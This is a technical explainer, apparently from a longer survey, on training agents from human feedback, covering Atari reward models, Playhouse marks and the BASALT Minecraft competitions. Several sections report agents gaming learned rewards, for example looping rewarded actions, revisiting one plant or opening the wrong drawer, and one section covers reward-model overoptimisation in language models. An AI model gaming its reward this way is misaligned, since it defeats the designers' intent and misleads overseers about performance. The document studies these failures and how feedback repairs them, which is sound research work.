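The agent had found behaviour that the reward model wrongly scored highly. The researchers suggest that badly timed rewards were partly responsible. Rewards that come slightly too early or too late still add up to about the right total over a minute of normal play, but an agent may learn to trigger them repeatedly without finishing the action that earns points.

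Agents can get into loops like these without a learned reward, as the boat in CoastRunners did. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), a study of how agents exploit flawed rewards, mentions earlier agents that repeated small rewarded actions in the Atari games Elevator Action, Kangaroo and Bank Heist. A learned reward can contain the game's own loopholes as well as new ones caused by mistakes in the model.

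McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, investigated why a reward model that worked for the original agent can fail when used to train a new one. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. Longer training improved the original agent's performance but worsened that of new agents trained on the finished reward model.

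The comparisons themselves probably explain this. An agent that trains for longer between rounds quickly becomes good, so most of its clips show good running. The reward model then gets few examples of the steps between falling over and running well, which an untrained agent needs to learn. The same could happen when all the clips come from a competent cloned policy. When reusing such a reward model, it is probably better to start the new agent from the clone than from random weights.

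McKinney and colleagues also studied a small world with two rooms, in which the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. The original agents seldom visited the outer room, so the reward model's predictions there were mostly unreliable and sometimes far too high. Some new agents trained with a single reward model pursued these false rewards and scored almost nothing, but every new agent trained with an ensemble of five did at least as well as the original. These tasks were much simpler than Atari, so the explanation may not cover all the failures in Atari games.

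### Why continued labelling repaired the reward

The original Atari agents also exploited loopholes in the learned reward. Sometimes the predicted reward rose while the true score fell, especially when the annotators' answers contained errors. But these drops were temporary, because annotators kept judging the agent's latest play.

When a loophole earns high reward, the agent uses it more often, so it appears in more of the clips the annotator compares. If a useless loop fills 20 percent of the agent's play, 32 percent of randomly chosen pairs of clips show the loop beside something else ($2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$). The annotator prefers the other clip, the reward model learns to give the loop less reward, and the agent stops using it. The agent recalculates old rewards, so loops in its memory lose value too.

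Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback was frozen. They concluded that keeping a person in the training loop effectively prevents reward hacking in Atari games.

However, continued labelling corrects a loophole only after the agent has used it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) makes this point about all feedback on an agent's own behaviour, and suggests also asking people about situations that have not happened yet. A few hours of bad play in a game do no harm but waste training. In the Atari experiments, annotators labelled clips about every six hours. Between sessions, the agent played about 1.2 million steps, or 22 hours of game time, with an uncorrected reward.

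The method also depends on people recognising the loophole. A ten-second loop may look like purposeful play in a 1.7-second clip. Because people are scheduled to give only about five answers per round at the end of training, a loophole that appears late takes longer to correct.

### Newer tests of continued feedback

Work from 2025 and 2026 supports labelling the agent's newest behaviour, but also shows that more feedback does not always make the reward safe.

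*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* includes a test in a small simulated garden. The agent should visit every tomato plant, and only the first visit to each plant counts. Among the episodes the synthetic annotator compared, those with more visits were always better. After 1,800 comparisons, the reward model had learned to reward every visit, including repeat visits, so the agent stayed at a single plant.

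New comparisons could correct this fault, but the agent's performance then rose and fell from one round to the next. A small change in the learned reward could lead to a completely different policy with a new fault. When this happens, the final agent's quality depends on when training stops, and a designer without a true score cannot easily tell good rounds from bad ones.

The researchers got steadier results by changing which episodes they compared. Their method learns a correction to a flawed reward written by a person. In each round, the annotator compares the current agent with a fixed reference policy, which in three of the four tasks was a clone of earlier decisions or of expert behaviour. When the written reward ranks a pair wrongly, training mainly lowers the reward for the rejected episode instead of raising it for the preferred one. The agent is therefore less likely to learn to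 copy the reference policy's mistakes.

The method matched or beat every alternative in all four tasks, and it was much more stable in three of them. It worked almost as well with a random reference policy, so the contrast between the two policies seems to matter more than the reference policy's skill. But it needs a written reward that contains some useful information. It also used between 361 and 6,241 synthetic comparisons per round, and the higher number would be impractical for people to provide.

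*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) tested learned rewards on simulated robots that start from a cloned policy. The agent keeps this policy fixed. At each step, it makes 256 slightly different versions of the clone's plan, looks 20 steps ahead in a simulator, and scores each plan with the reward model. It then takes the first action of a weighted average of the plans. A gentle search gives all the plans similar weights, while a hard search gives nearly all the weight to the highest-scoring ones.

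The danger of a hard search follows from a simple bound. Let $\hat\Delta$ be the improvement that the reward model predicts, $\Delta$ the true improvement, and $\sigma_e$ the spread of the reward model's errors across the plans. Then

$$\Delta \ge \hat\Delta - \sigma_e s$$

where $s$ measures how unevenly the search weights the plans. If all the weight goes to the best $k$ of $N$ plans, $s = \sqrt{N/k - 1}$. Suppose the errors have a spread of 1. If the best 64 of 256 plans share the weight and have a predicted gain of 2.5, the true gain is at least $2.5 - 1.7 = 0.8$. The single best plan might have a predicted gain of 5.5, but $s$ is then about 16, so the plan could be worse than no search by more than 10. A hard search picks the plans with the highest predicted rewards, and these are often the plans that the reward model overrates most.

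In one task, a robot arm had to open a drawer. The cloned policy succeeded in all ten runs. One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of clips without knowing which had the higher score, and agreed with the true ranking on 97.6 percent of the non-tied pairs. The arm opened the drawer in all 20 runs with a gentle search, but failed in all 20 with a hard search.

Much of the trouble came from ties, the 55 of 300 pairs in which the annotator could not decide between the clips. When the researchers labelled every pair in its true order, the arm opened the drawer in six of ten runs, even with a hard search. When they used the true order but left out those 55 pairs, it never opened the drawer. A planner has to choose between very similar plans, and people find these close cases hardest to judge.

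Bakshi and Bose then tested a form of continued feedback with synthetic comparisons. With 500 comparisons of ordinary recordings, a hard search opened the drawer in 11 of 20 runs. When half of the 500 comparisons instead came from the planner's own behaviour, the search succeeded in 8 of 10. When they also trained five reward models and penalised plans that the models scored differently, it succeeded in all 10 and scored higher than the clone, matching the result from 2,000 ordinary comparisons. This is good evidence for judging the agent's newest behaviour, though it comes from one task and one extra round of labels.

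Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) found similar results with language models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Exploitation of the reward model tended to decrease as they collected new feedback and retrained, but with some ways of starting the policy in each round, it often failed to recover from early exploitation. *OPRIDE* (2026) used 15 human evaluators and five Atari games, and its method did better than the alternatives in all five. However, its agents learned from fixed recordings, so the experiment did not test whether people can correct a loophole as an agent discovers it.

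The newer studies support a weaker form of the 2018 conclusion. New judgments can repair a learned reward, and help most when they cover behavior the agent has just started, but they do not reliably prevent reward hacking. None of these studies repeats the Atari test with people judging an agent throughout its training.

### Warning signs

The most direct sign of reward hacking is that predicted reward rises but play doesn't improve. Since a real project may have no true score, annotators can compare new episodes with episodes from an earlier version of the agent. If they prefer the earlier version but the reward model scores the new one higher, the agent has probably found a loophole. Watching several minutes of play at a time helps, because loops, long periods of inactivity and deliberate restarts are easy to miss in short clips.

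A reward model's accuracy on old comparisons is a poor guide to whether it is safe to optimise. One of Bakshi and Bose's reward models predicted 88 percent of held-out answers correctly, but its scores for the planner's candidate plans had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true results. They suggest checking the model on about 100 pairs of these plans and searching less hard when it ranks them badly.

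It helps if the person checking the reward model did not supply its original labels, because someone who shares the model's mistakes cannot detect them. When the person who had supplied the original drawer labels also judged the 100 pairs, the reward model looked more reliable than it was, and the arm opened the drawer in only five of ten runs. When the other researcher judged the pairs, the arm succeeded in all ten.

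A rising success rate can hide a rise in one kind of failure. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a frozen reward model that judged camera images. The robot's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which it opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. When the researchers instead trained it on the simulator's record of success, its success rate rose by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate hardly changed. The difference between the two rewards also appeared on a real robot.

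The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how successes and wrong-drawer errors can both become more common. Suppose a robot's policy succeeds in 15 percent of runs, opens the wrong drawer in 15 percent and achieves nothing in 70 percent. The reward model gives these outcomes 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. With $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy succeeds in 31 percent of runs and opens the wrong drawer in 25 percent. The error becomes more common even though the reward model correctly ranks success highest, because both outcomes replace runs in which the robot achieved nothing.

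A designer can find this problem before reinforcement learning begins by sorting the cloned policy's episodes by type of failure and comparing each group's average predicted reward with that of the episodes it could replace. A failure with an unusually high predicted reward is likely to become more common. Luo and colleagues used this rule in a second task, block stacking, to predict which of three arrangements would go wrong. Training raised the share of runs in which the robot stacked the wrong block from 20 to 69 percent in that arrangement, but did not raise it in the other two.

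Designers should save every version of the agent because results can swing widely between rounds, and the last version may not be the best. Before reusing a finished reward model, they can train a new agent on it and have people judge the result. A good result shows only that the reward model works for a similar amount of training. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, new agents trained on a repaired reward learned to manage a simulated patient's insulin almost perfectly, but got worse when trained for much longer.

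## A 3D household agent trained on marks that people placed in recordings

In Atari, researchers could check a learned reward against the game's hidden score. DeepMind's Playhouse, the simulated house in which a setter gives requests to a solver, has no score. The setter might ask for a book from the living room or ask how many candles are on the table. A program can't reliably check whether the solver has fulfilled such requests, because people word them in countless ways and disagree about what counts as "near" or "in a row".

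In 2022, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team started with a solver trained to imitate human play and improved it using more than five million marks that annotators had placed in recordings. The company later moved on to SIMA agents. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) describes training them to follow instructions in many 3D worlds, including commercial games.

### The cloned solver

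*Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (Interactive Agents Team, 2021) describes the clone. Pairs of people played five-minute episodes totalling 2.94 years. The setter often received a general prompt, such as to ask whether some object exists, and looked round the house before turning it into a specific request. The training recordings contain about 779,000 different instructions, which took 39 seconds each on average.

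The agent sees a picture of 96 by 72 pixels and the text of the conversation. It makes a decision 3.75 times a second, each time choosing its next eight movements and whether to speak. The team trained it with the usual cloning loss and a second loss for recognising whether a picture and a piece of text came from the same recording. Live users judged the agent successful in just over 70 percent of interactions, about three quarters of the human rate.

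According to DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022), cloning had to come first because people can hardly interact with an agent that moves at random and talks nonsense. But cloning gives every moment equal weight, and players in the recordings were idle 69 percent of the time on average, so the moment when a solver grasps the right object makes up a tiny part of the loss.

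### From marks to a reward

Annotators marked the moments when the solver made progress or went wrong. The team's reward model, the *inter-temporal Bradley–Terry model*, treats these marks as comparisons between moments in the same episode. It gives each moment a number, its *utility*, based on everything the solver has seen and heard up to then. The later of two moments should have the higher utility if the mark between them is positive, and the lower utility if it is negative.

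For an earlier moment with utility $u_1$ and a later one with utility $u_2$, the loss is

$$L = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma(u_2 - u_1) & \text{if there are only positive marks between them} \\ -\log \sigma(u_1 - u_2) & \text{if there are only negative marks} \\ C\,(u_2 - u_1)^2 & \text{if there are no marks} \end{cases}$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $C$ is a fixed weight. Training ignores pairs with both kinds of mark between them. This loss comes from the algorithm in the appendix of *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The equation in the main text has signs that don't match it, and minimising that version would push correctly ordered moments apart without limit.

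Suppose the setter asks for an orange duck on the bedroom shelf. The model gives a utility of 0.2 just before the solver picks up the duck and 0.9 just after. The loss is 0.40 if an annotator marked the pickup as progress and 1.10 if they marked it as a mistake. With no mark, the loss is $0.49C$, and training moves the two utilities closer together. This keeps the utility roughly constant while nothing important happens.

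The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

$$r_t = U_{t+1} - U_t$$

Now suppose the solver drops the duck in the wrong room and the utility falls from 0.9 to 0.3. The pickup gave a reward of 0.7 and the drop gives a reward of -0.6, for a total of 0.1. This total equals the final utility minus the first, $0.3 - 0.2$, because the 0.9 in the middle cancels out. An agent that keeps picking up and dropping the duck therefore gains no net reward, provided the utility returns to the same value each time. This avoids the "reward pits" that coaching created in Atari.

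However, the middle terms cancel only if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. The team used a discount of 0.96, which can make an early gain worthwhile even if the agent soon undoes it. If the drop comes one decision after the pickup, the total is $0.7 - 0.96 \times 0.6 = 0.124$. If the solver holds the duck for 25 decisions first, or about seven seconds, the drop subtracts only 0.22 and the total rises to 0.48.

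*World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows algebraically that, for a similar reward, the middle terms cancel again if the reward is $\gamma U_{t+1} - U_t$ and the agent adds up its rewards with the same discount $\gamma$. But this correction would not have suited the Playhouse agent, because Zhao and colleagues add the change in progress to a separate reward for completing the task, and the Playhouse agent had no other reward. With the correction, its discounted total would depend only on the utility at the start, which it can't change, and the utility at the end. In a 39-second interaction, the final utility would count for less than 0.3 percent of its value, so the agent would have almost nothing to learn from.

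#### Invented mistakes and a rival model

The team also created artificial examples of bad behaviour. For each episode, with a probability of 0.33, a program replaced the setter's instruction, or something the solver had said, with text from another episode. For example, a recording of a solver fetching a duck might be paired with a request to count the chairs. Such examples train the reward model to match behaviour to the instruction, instead of rewarding any well-executed pickup.

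The team tried another reward model, which predicted at every step whether an annotator would place a positive mark, a negative mark or none. The agent received a reward of 1, −1 or 0 respectively. The model was *autoregressive*, meaning that it also took its own earlier predictions into account. The agent trained with it beat the clone but did significantly worse than the one trained on utilities.

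Timing may explain the difference. Only around 1 percent of the agent's decisions coincided with a mark, and two people might mark the same event a second apart. A model that predicts marks has to get the moment right, while the utility model only has to learn that things were better after the event than before it.

### Training against replayed instructions

For reinforcement learning, the team took episodes from its recordings, rebuilt each one's house layout and replayed everything the setter had done, while the agent acted freely as the solver. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) had already used replayed setters to test agents, but here the replays provided the training tasks.

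A replayed setter can't react to the agent. If the agent asks which of two balls the setter means, it gets an answer only if the original solver happened to ask the same thing at about the same time. Otherwise, it gets no practice using the answer. The next instruction arrives when it did in the recording, even if the agent is still working on the last one. The agent also practises only requests that somebody has already made.

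To get around these limits, the team cloned setters as well as solvers and let the two play together. Solvers trained this way did as well as the others with live users and on easier test scenarios. They did significantly worse on difficult scenarios, so cloned setters could not yet fully replace recorded ones.

Training started from the cloned solver and combined cloning with reinforcement learning. Half of each batch came from recordings of two people and half from replays. The main part of the loss was

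$$L_{\text{BC}}^{\text{move}} + 5 L_{\text{BC}}^{\text{talk}} + 0.5 L_{\text{RL}}^{\text{move}} + 0.1 L_{\text{RL}}^{\text{talk}}$$

The team added a loss for matching pictures with text and a loss for predicting future reward, each with a weight of 1. They also applied a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, but only to the agent's decision about when to speak. The agent's other decisions didn't need the penalty, probably because the cloning loss already kept the agent close to human play.

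Cloning had twice the weight of reinforcement learning for movement and 50 times the weight for language. Because the losses have different sizes, these ratios measure influence only roughly, but they suggest that the learned reward could change what the agent said less than how it moved. This may partly explain why the agent later improved more at physical tasks than at answering questions.

### The Standardised Test Suite

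The most direct test is to let people use the agent and ask them whether it did what they wanted, but this is slow. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (Interactive Agents Team, 2022) reports that testing each agent this way took about 2,200 live episodes, or more than 180 hours of play. People also tend to give weaker agents easier instructions, which makes weaker and stronger agents look more alike than they are.

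The team's alternative, the Standardised Test Suite, gives every agent the same situations.

1. Researchers choose a scenario from recordings of people, such as a setter asking the solver to touch a candle with a pillow.
2. The simulator replays the start of the episode and forces the agent to repeat the original solver's actions, so that its memory contains what has happened so far.
3. At a fixed moment, usually after the instruction, the agent takes over. It attempts each scenario ten times.
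4. Annotators watch the recordings and mark the first success or failure.
5. The agent's score is the percentage of attempts that succeed.

The original suite had ten scenarios in each of 16 categories, and each agent made 1,600 attempts in total. It took less than a sixth as much human time as live testing. To check whether the suite ranked agents correctly, the team compared several rankings with the one from live users, using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings have the same order.

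| Test | Rank correlation with live evaluation |
|---|---|
| Standardised Test Suite | 0.81 |
| Scripted tasks with automatic scoring | 0.64 |
| How well the agent predicts human actions | 0.46 |

The suite can't test conversations or the handing over of objects, because the setter does nothing after the agent takes over. It also depends on restoring the exact state of an earlier episode, which is rarely possible outside simulation. Annotators also make mistakes, though they judged about 90 percent of a set of reference episodes correctly.

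The annotations can also train automatic judges. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model already trained on pictures and text, using about 547,000 Playhouse recordings. When new agents attempted familiar tasks, the model judged whether they had succeeded with 85 percent accuracy, close to the 88 percent for people. These figures give successes and failures equal weight, so guessing scores 50 percent. On tasks absent from its training data, such as hitting one object with another, its accuracy fell to 59 percent. A judge built specially for the Playhouse did no better than guessing on these tasks. Such judges could therefore speed up repeated tests, but not tests of new requests.

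### How much the agent improved

The team first tested the agents on scripted tasks, which never contributed to the agent's reward. In one, the solver had to put a named object next to another. The clone stopped improving at this after about 700,000 training updates, while adding reinforcement learning roughly doubled its success rate. The agent trained with reinforcement learning also beat the clone on the other five scripted tasks, which included lifting, counting and naming colours.

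The agent had 71 million parameters, but it outperformed a clone with 165 million on the scripted tasks and on a new, deliberately hard version of the test suite. The new version had 162 scenarios from episodes in which the team had asked setters to challenge the agent. Reinforcement learning helped at every network size the team tried, from 5 million to 165 million parameters.

With live users, the agent succeeded 89 percent of the time, which was 93 percent of the human rate (92 percent elsewhere in the paper and in DeepMind's summary). It also finished tasks faster than the clone. The comparison with the clone may understate the improvement, since people tend to give better agents harder instructions.

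Another agent, trained on the automatic scores for the six scripted tasks, shows why the team collected human marks. It did well on those tasks but poorly when people judged its attempts at the requests in the test suite. Skills that scored well on fixed instructions did not carry over to the way people actually ask for things.

These results are good evidence that the procedure works outside games with a score. However, the team didn't establish how much feedback the agent needed, so a smaller team can't tell whether 50,000 marks would be worth collecting.

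### Two rounds of tower building

The team also tested whether a second round of feedback would help, using only requests to build a tower. Setters chose the details, such as which objects to stack and where.

The clone first played 55,000 episodes with people. Annotators marked the recordings, and the team used the marks to train a reward model, then used that model to train a new agent, starting from the clone. The new agent played another 66,000 episodes, which annotators also marked. The team trained a second reward model on both sets and used it to train a second agent, again starting from the clone. In a test suite made for this task, the clone succeeded in 28 percent of attempts, the first new agent in 57 percent, the second in 72 percent and people in 61 percent.

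The training data for the second agent's reward model included newer behaviour, but also more than twice as many episodes. The experiment can't separate these effects, because the team didn't compare this agent with one trained on 121,000 episodes of the clone's play. If every episode lasted the usual five minutes, the improvement also took about 10,000 hours of human play, not counting the time spent marking recordings.

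On the original test suite, the average human scored about 73 percent and experts came close to 100, so a human score of 61 percent on towers does not mean that the task is too hard for people. The team examined 100 human attempts that annotators had marked as failures. In 25 the player had not tried, in 13 time ran out, and in 21 the player was imprecise or had trouble with the controls. The other 41 were due to the judging. The annotator was plainly wrong in 11 of these, and in the other 30 the annotator was very strict or the answer was ambiguous. The second agent was thus more reliable than the average participant under these conditions, which is a lower standard than skilled human play.

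### Why judging local progress may make an agent short-sighted

The team warned that marks may favour immediate progress over long-term goals. For example, the solver might have to take apart a tower built on a small, unstable book to put a larger book underneath. An annotator who sees the tower come down may mark this as a step backwards, and the agent may learn to leave the tower as it is.

In principle, later reward can make up for this. If the utility falls from 0.6 to 0.3 when the tower comes down and rises to 0.9 when the solver has rebuilt it, the undiscounted total is a gain of 0.3. But with a discount of 0.96 and 30 decisions (eight seconds) between the two events, the later gain of 0.6 counts for only 0.18. The total is then −0.12, so the agent does better by leaving the bad tower alone. Discounting makes the team's concern more serious, although the cloning loss may offset some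 of this effect if people in the recordings often rebuild their towers.

The utilities may also be wrong. Training ignores pairs of moments with both positive and negative marks between them, so the model gets no direct comparison of the rebuilt tower with the original. The team suggests having people judge longer stretches of play. That would capture delayed benefits, but each judgment would take longer and the agent would receive fewer signals about what it did right.

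The same problem arises in robotics, where a robot may need to let go of an object to get a better grip. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, point out that a reward model based on the distance to a goal picture can score this as a setback, while a model that learned progress from elapsed time can reward letting go even when it serves no purpose. They tested 27 models on recordings of real robots and found that the scores within a run tracked how far the run had gone more closely than the state of the task. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (PRM-as-a-Judge Team, 2026) provides a collection of intervals from robot recordings for testing more specifically whether a model can distinguish rising from falling progress.

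Comparisons within a recording can still be useful. In *Event2Reward*, Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on events such as a robot dropping a cup and picking it up again. The model was trained to score moments between the drop and the recovery lower than those before or after. It also learned a general scale of progress from elapsed time in successful runs. In four simulated tasks, robots trained with this reward averaged a success rate of 36.7 percent over the course of training. The rate was 19.4 percent when the researchers replaced the comparisons within runs with preferences between whole runs.

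When the model was trained on the comparisons alone, without the elapsed-time labels, its scores varied by only about 0.002 within a run, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the robot received almost no reward for making progress. The Playhouse loss is less prone to this because it keeps falling as the gap in scores between moments on either side of a mark widens.

Dropping a cup is a real loss of progress, so these experiments don't test whether a robot learns to undo some of its work when the task requires it. A simple precaution in the Playhouse would be to tell annotators to watch how an action turns out before marking it, and to mark taking the tower apart as progress if it leads to a better tower.

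## Minecraft tasks that only people can judge

The Playhouse team trained on millions of human judgments. The 2021 and 2022 BASALT competitions tested what outside teams could do with far fewer judgments in Minecraft tasks that also have no score.

Shah and colleagues, who proposed the competition, considered Atari a weak test of learning from people, because the games reveal much of what a player should do. In many of them, an agent that plays badly dies or gets stuck, so even agents that never see the score and only look for novelty often do well. Minecraft doesn't push players towards any particular goal.

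### Four tasks and a small budget

The teams received a short description of each task and recordings of people doing it. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) gives the 2022 time limits listed below.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cave | Find a natural cave, without digging down to it, and stop inside | 3 minutes |
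| Waterfall | Make a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic picture of it | 5 minutes |
| Animal pen | Build a pen beside a village house and get two animals of the same kind into it, without harming the village | 5 minutes |
| House | Build a house in the style of the village, without harming the village, and show it from all sides | 12 minutes |

Minecraft has no camera, so the agent's view when it threw a snowball (in 2021) or pressed Escape (in 2022) counted as its picture.

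Teams could use almost any method, including hand-written rules, but could not extract hidden information from the game. To check the leading entries, the organisers retrained them with at most four days of computing and ten hours of live human feedback for all four tasks together. In 2022, the computer used for retraining had one NVIDIA K80, a graphics card from 2014.

Ten hours of feedback is two and a half hours per task. At 750 answers an hour, a realistic rate for short Atari clips, that is enough time for about 1,900 comparisons. But people who compared complete videos in the 2022 judging took about five minutes per pair, and at that speed two and a half hours is enough for only 30.

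### From paired videos to scores

For the final ranking, human judges watched pairs of agents attempt the same task in the same Minecraft world and, for each pair, chose the better agent or called a draw. A system called TrueSkill then turned thousands of these judgments into ratings.

TrueSkill represents its estimate of an agent's skill as a bell curve. The mean is the best estimate, and the standard deviation measures the uncertainty. When one agent beats another, the winner's mean rises and the loser's falls, and both change more if the result was surprising or the ratings were uncertain. The older Elo system doesn't measure uncertainty. In 2022, the organisers used TrueSkill's uncertainty estimates to choose the most informative pairs of videos.

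Each agent had a separate rating $x$ for each task. To combine the tasks, the organisers converted it to

$$\frac{x - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 1)}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the agents' ratings in that task. They then averaged the four results. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 4, an agent 6 points above the mean scores 1.5. If all the agents behave almost identically and the standard deviation is only 0.2, an agent 0.1 above the mean scores 0.1. Without the minimum of 1 in the formula, it would score 0.5 for a difference that is probably noise.

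A score of 0 is the average of one group of agents. The 2022 group included two expert human players and an agent that acted at random, so the 2022 scores cannot be compared with those from 2021.

Judges called 80 percent of pairs a draw in 2021, but in 2022 they did so for only 28 percent of pairs for caves, 31 percent for waterfalls, and 44 percent each for pens and houses. Milani and colleagues note that the judges had changed from contract workers to people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which may explain the drop. Including the human experts and the random agent in the comparisons probably also made many pairs easier to decide. The lower draw rate is therefore weak evidence that the submitted agents had become easier to tell apart.

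The 2022 judges had to pass a short Minecraft quiz and give a written reason of at least 100 characters for every choice. The organisers read the reasons and removed 417 answers, about 12 percent, for problems such as duplicated or irrelevant text, which left 3,049 answers from 65 people. The judging cost $14,849, or nearly $5 per usable answer, whereas Christiano and colleagues had estimated less than a cent for each comparison of short clips.

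### The 2021 winners

Ten teams entered agents for all four tasks in 2021. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports the scores for the top three and the organisers' cloned policy.

| Agent | Average | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | 0.67 | −0.23 | 2.81 | 0.15 | −0.06 |
| Obsidian | 0.61 | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
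| NotYourRL | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Cloning baseline | −0.21 | −0.26 | −0.43 | −0.04 | −0.12 |

The top three teams scored well above the fourth, which averaged 0.05, but their scores were so close that a second round of judging might have changed their order. KAIROS won entirely because of the waterfall task. No team made much progress on building houses.

#### KAIROS: a clone that walks and scripts that build

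*Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent built by KAIROS, a team from the US Army Research Laboratory and two universities. The team divided each task into steps. A policy trained by behavioural cloning moved the agent around, and an image classifier, trained on 81,888 frames that people had labelled, recognised things such as caves, animals and open ground. Hand-written rules used the classifier's output to choose the next step, and scripts did the building.

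The agent also estimated its position from its own actions. A Minecraft character walks 4.317 metres a second and the game runs at 20 frames a second, so each frame of walking counted as 0.216 metres. With this rough map, the agent could return to animals it had seen before building the pen. The estimate drifted whenever the agent kept trying to walk through an obstacle.

After the competition, the team collected 268 comparisons from seven people between this agent, two alternatives and human players. On task performance, the full agent had a TrueSkill rating of 25.5, compared with 24.2 for a version that moved at random instead of using the cloned policy, 20.3 for a plain clone and 32.6 for people. The uncertainties were between 1.4 and 1.9, so the test doesn't clearly show that the cloned policy helped. Most of the advantage over the plain clone came from the scripts and the classifier.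 The agent rated slightly above people on the waterfall task, though not all the human recordings showed a completed task.

#### Obsidian: a reward and a policy from one network

Obsidian used only the demonstrations. Its method was IQ-Learn, from Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*. Many methods that infer a reward from demonstrations alternate between training a reward model and training a policy, which is often unstable. IQ-Learn trains a single network of action values $Q(s,a)$ and calculates both the policy and the reward from it:

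$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}, \qquad r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

Here $s'$ is the next situation and $V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$ is the overall value of a situation. If two actions have values of 2 and 1, the policy chooses the first with probability 0.73. If that action leads to a situation with a value of 1.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the action's implied reward is $2 - 0.9 \times 1.5 = 0.65$.

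Training looks for the values that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\left[\phi(r(s,a))\right] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[V(s_0)]$$

where $s_0$ is a starting situation and $\phi$ limits the benefit of very large rewards, for example $\phi(r) = r - \alpha r^2$ with a small positive $\alpha$. The first part raises the implied reward for what people did. The second lowers the value of the starting situations, so the network cannot do well simply by raising every value. Ordinary cloning fits each action separately, but here each value also depends on the situation that follows, which tells the agent something about where its actions lead.

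Obsidian also trained on the agent's own play and gave the network a memory. With this memory, the agent learned to stay near a new waterfall and end the episode there, instead of wandering off.

#### NotYourRL: an accurate reward model that didn't help

NotYourRL followed Ibarz and colleagues' Atari procedure most closely, but it ran short of time, so it used a program instead of people to compare clips. The program ranked human clips above the agent's, the agent's above random play, and later clips above earlier ones.

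The reward model predicted these labels with over 80 percent accuracy in all four tasks, but training on its reward did not visibly improve the agent. The team submitted the agent trained by imitation alone.

The labels were probably too easy to predict, since smooth camera movement alone can reveal that a player is human. And if every later clip counts as better, an agent can get credit for reaching scenes that usually appear late in a recording. NotYourRL's result is evidence against these automatic labels, but it provides little evidence about human comparisons, because none of the top teams used live human feedback.

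### The 2022 competition

In 2022, the organisers gave every team many more demonstrations and VPT, the Minecraft policy that Baker and colleagues had cloned from online video. The baseline was VPT trained further by cloning demonstrations of the four tasks. Milani and colleagues report that all submitted agents could now move around the world, and differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently.

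| Agent | Average | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert human 2 | 2.43 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 |
| Expert human 1 | 2.17 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 |
| GoUp | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| UniTeam | 0.13 | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| voggite | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| Cloning baseline | −0.32 | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 |
| KAIROS | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 |
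| KABasalt | −0.38 | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 |
| Random actions | −1.35 | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 |

(The paper's text gives GoUp an overall score of 2.09, which doesn't match its own table.)

GoUp won with a design much like the one KAIROS used the year before. VPT moved the agent around, and networks trained on about 26,000 labelled images detected caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops. Scripts then handled the remaining steps, including building the pillars, walls and doors of the house.

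While playing, UniTeam used VPT to turn the current situation into a list of numbers, found the most similar moment in the demonstrations and copied what the person did next. It searched again when the two situations became too different, or after 128 steps.

The voggite team improved the cloning baseline by giving more weight to rare actions, such as emptying the bucket. The team finished third, but it also wrote rules that changed the agent's behaviour after those actions, so its ranking doesn't show how much the reweighting helped.

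The two winners that used scripts depended on human feedback in the form of labels for what was on the screen. A label such as "this is a cave" shows when a script should act, whereas an agent learning from a comparison between two videos has to work out which of several thousand actions made one better.

### Two entries that combined imitation with comparisons

For 2022, KAIROS dropped its scripts and developed *preference-based IQ-Learning*. People compared videos of the agent's attempts, and KAIROS used the Bradley–Terry model to train a reward model attached to VPT on their answers. It then trained the action values with two losses at once, an IQ-Learn loss that fitted them to the demonstrations and a reinforcement learning loss that fitted them to the learned reward.

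These goals can conflict because IQ-Learn's values already imply a reward, and people's comparisons may imply a different one. The agent then learns a compromise that depends on the weight of each loss.

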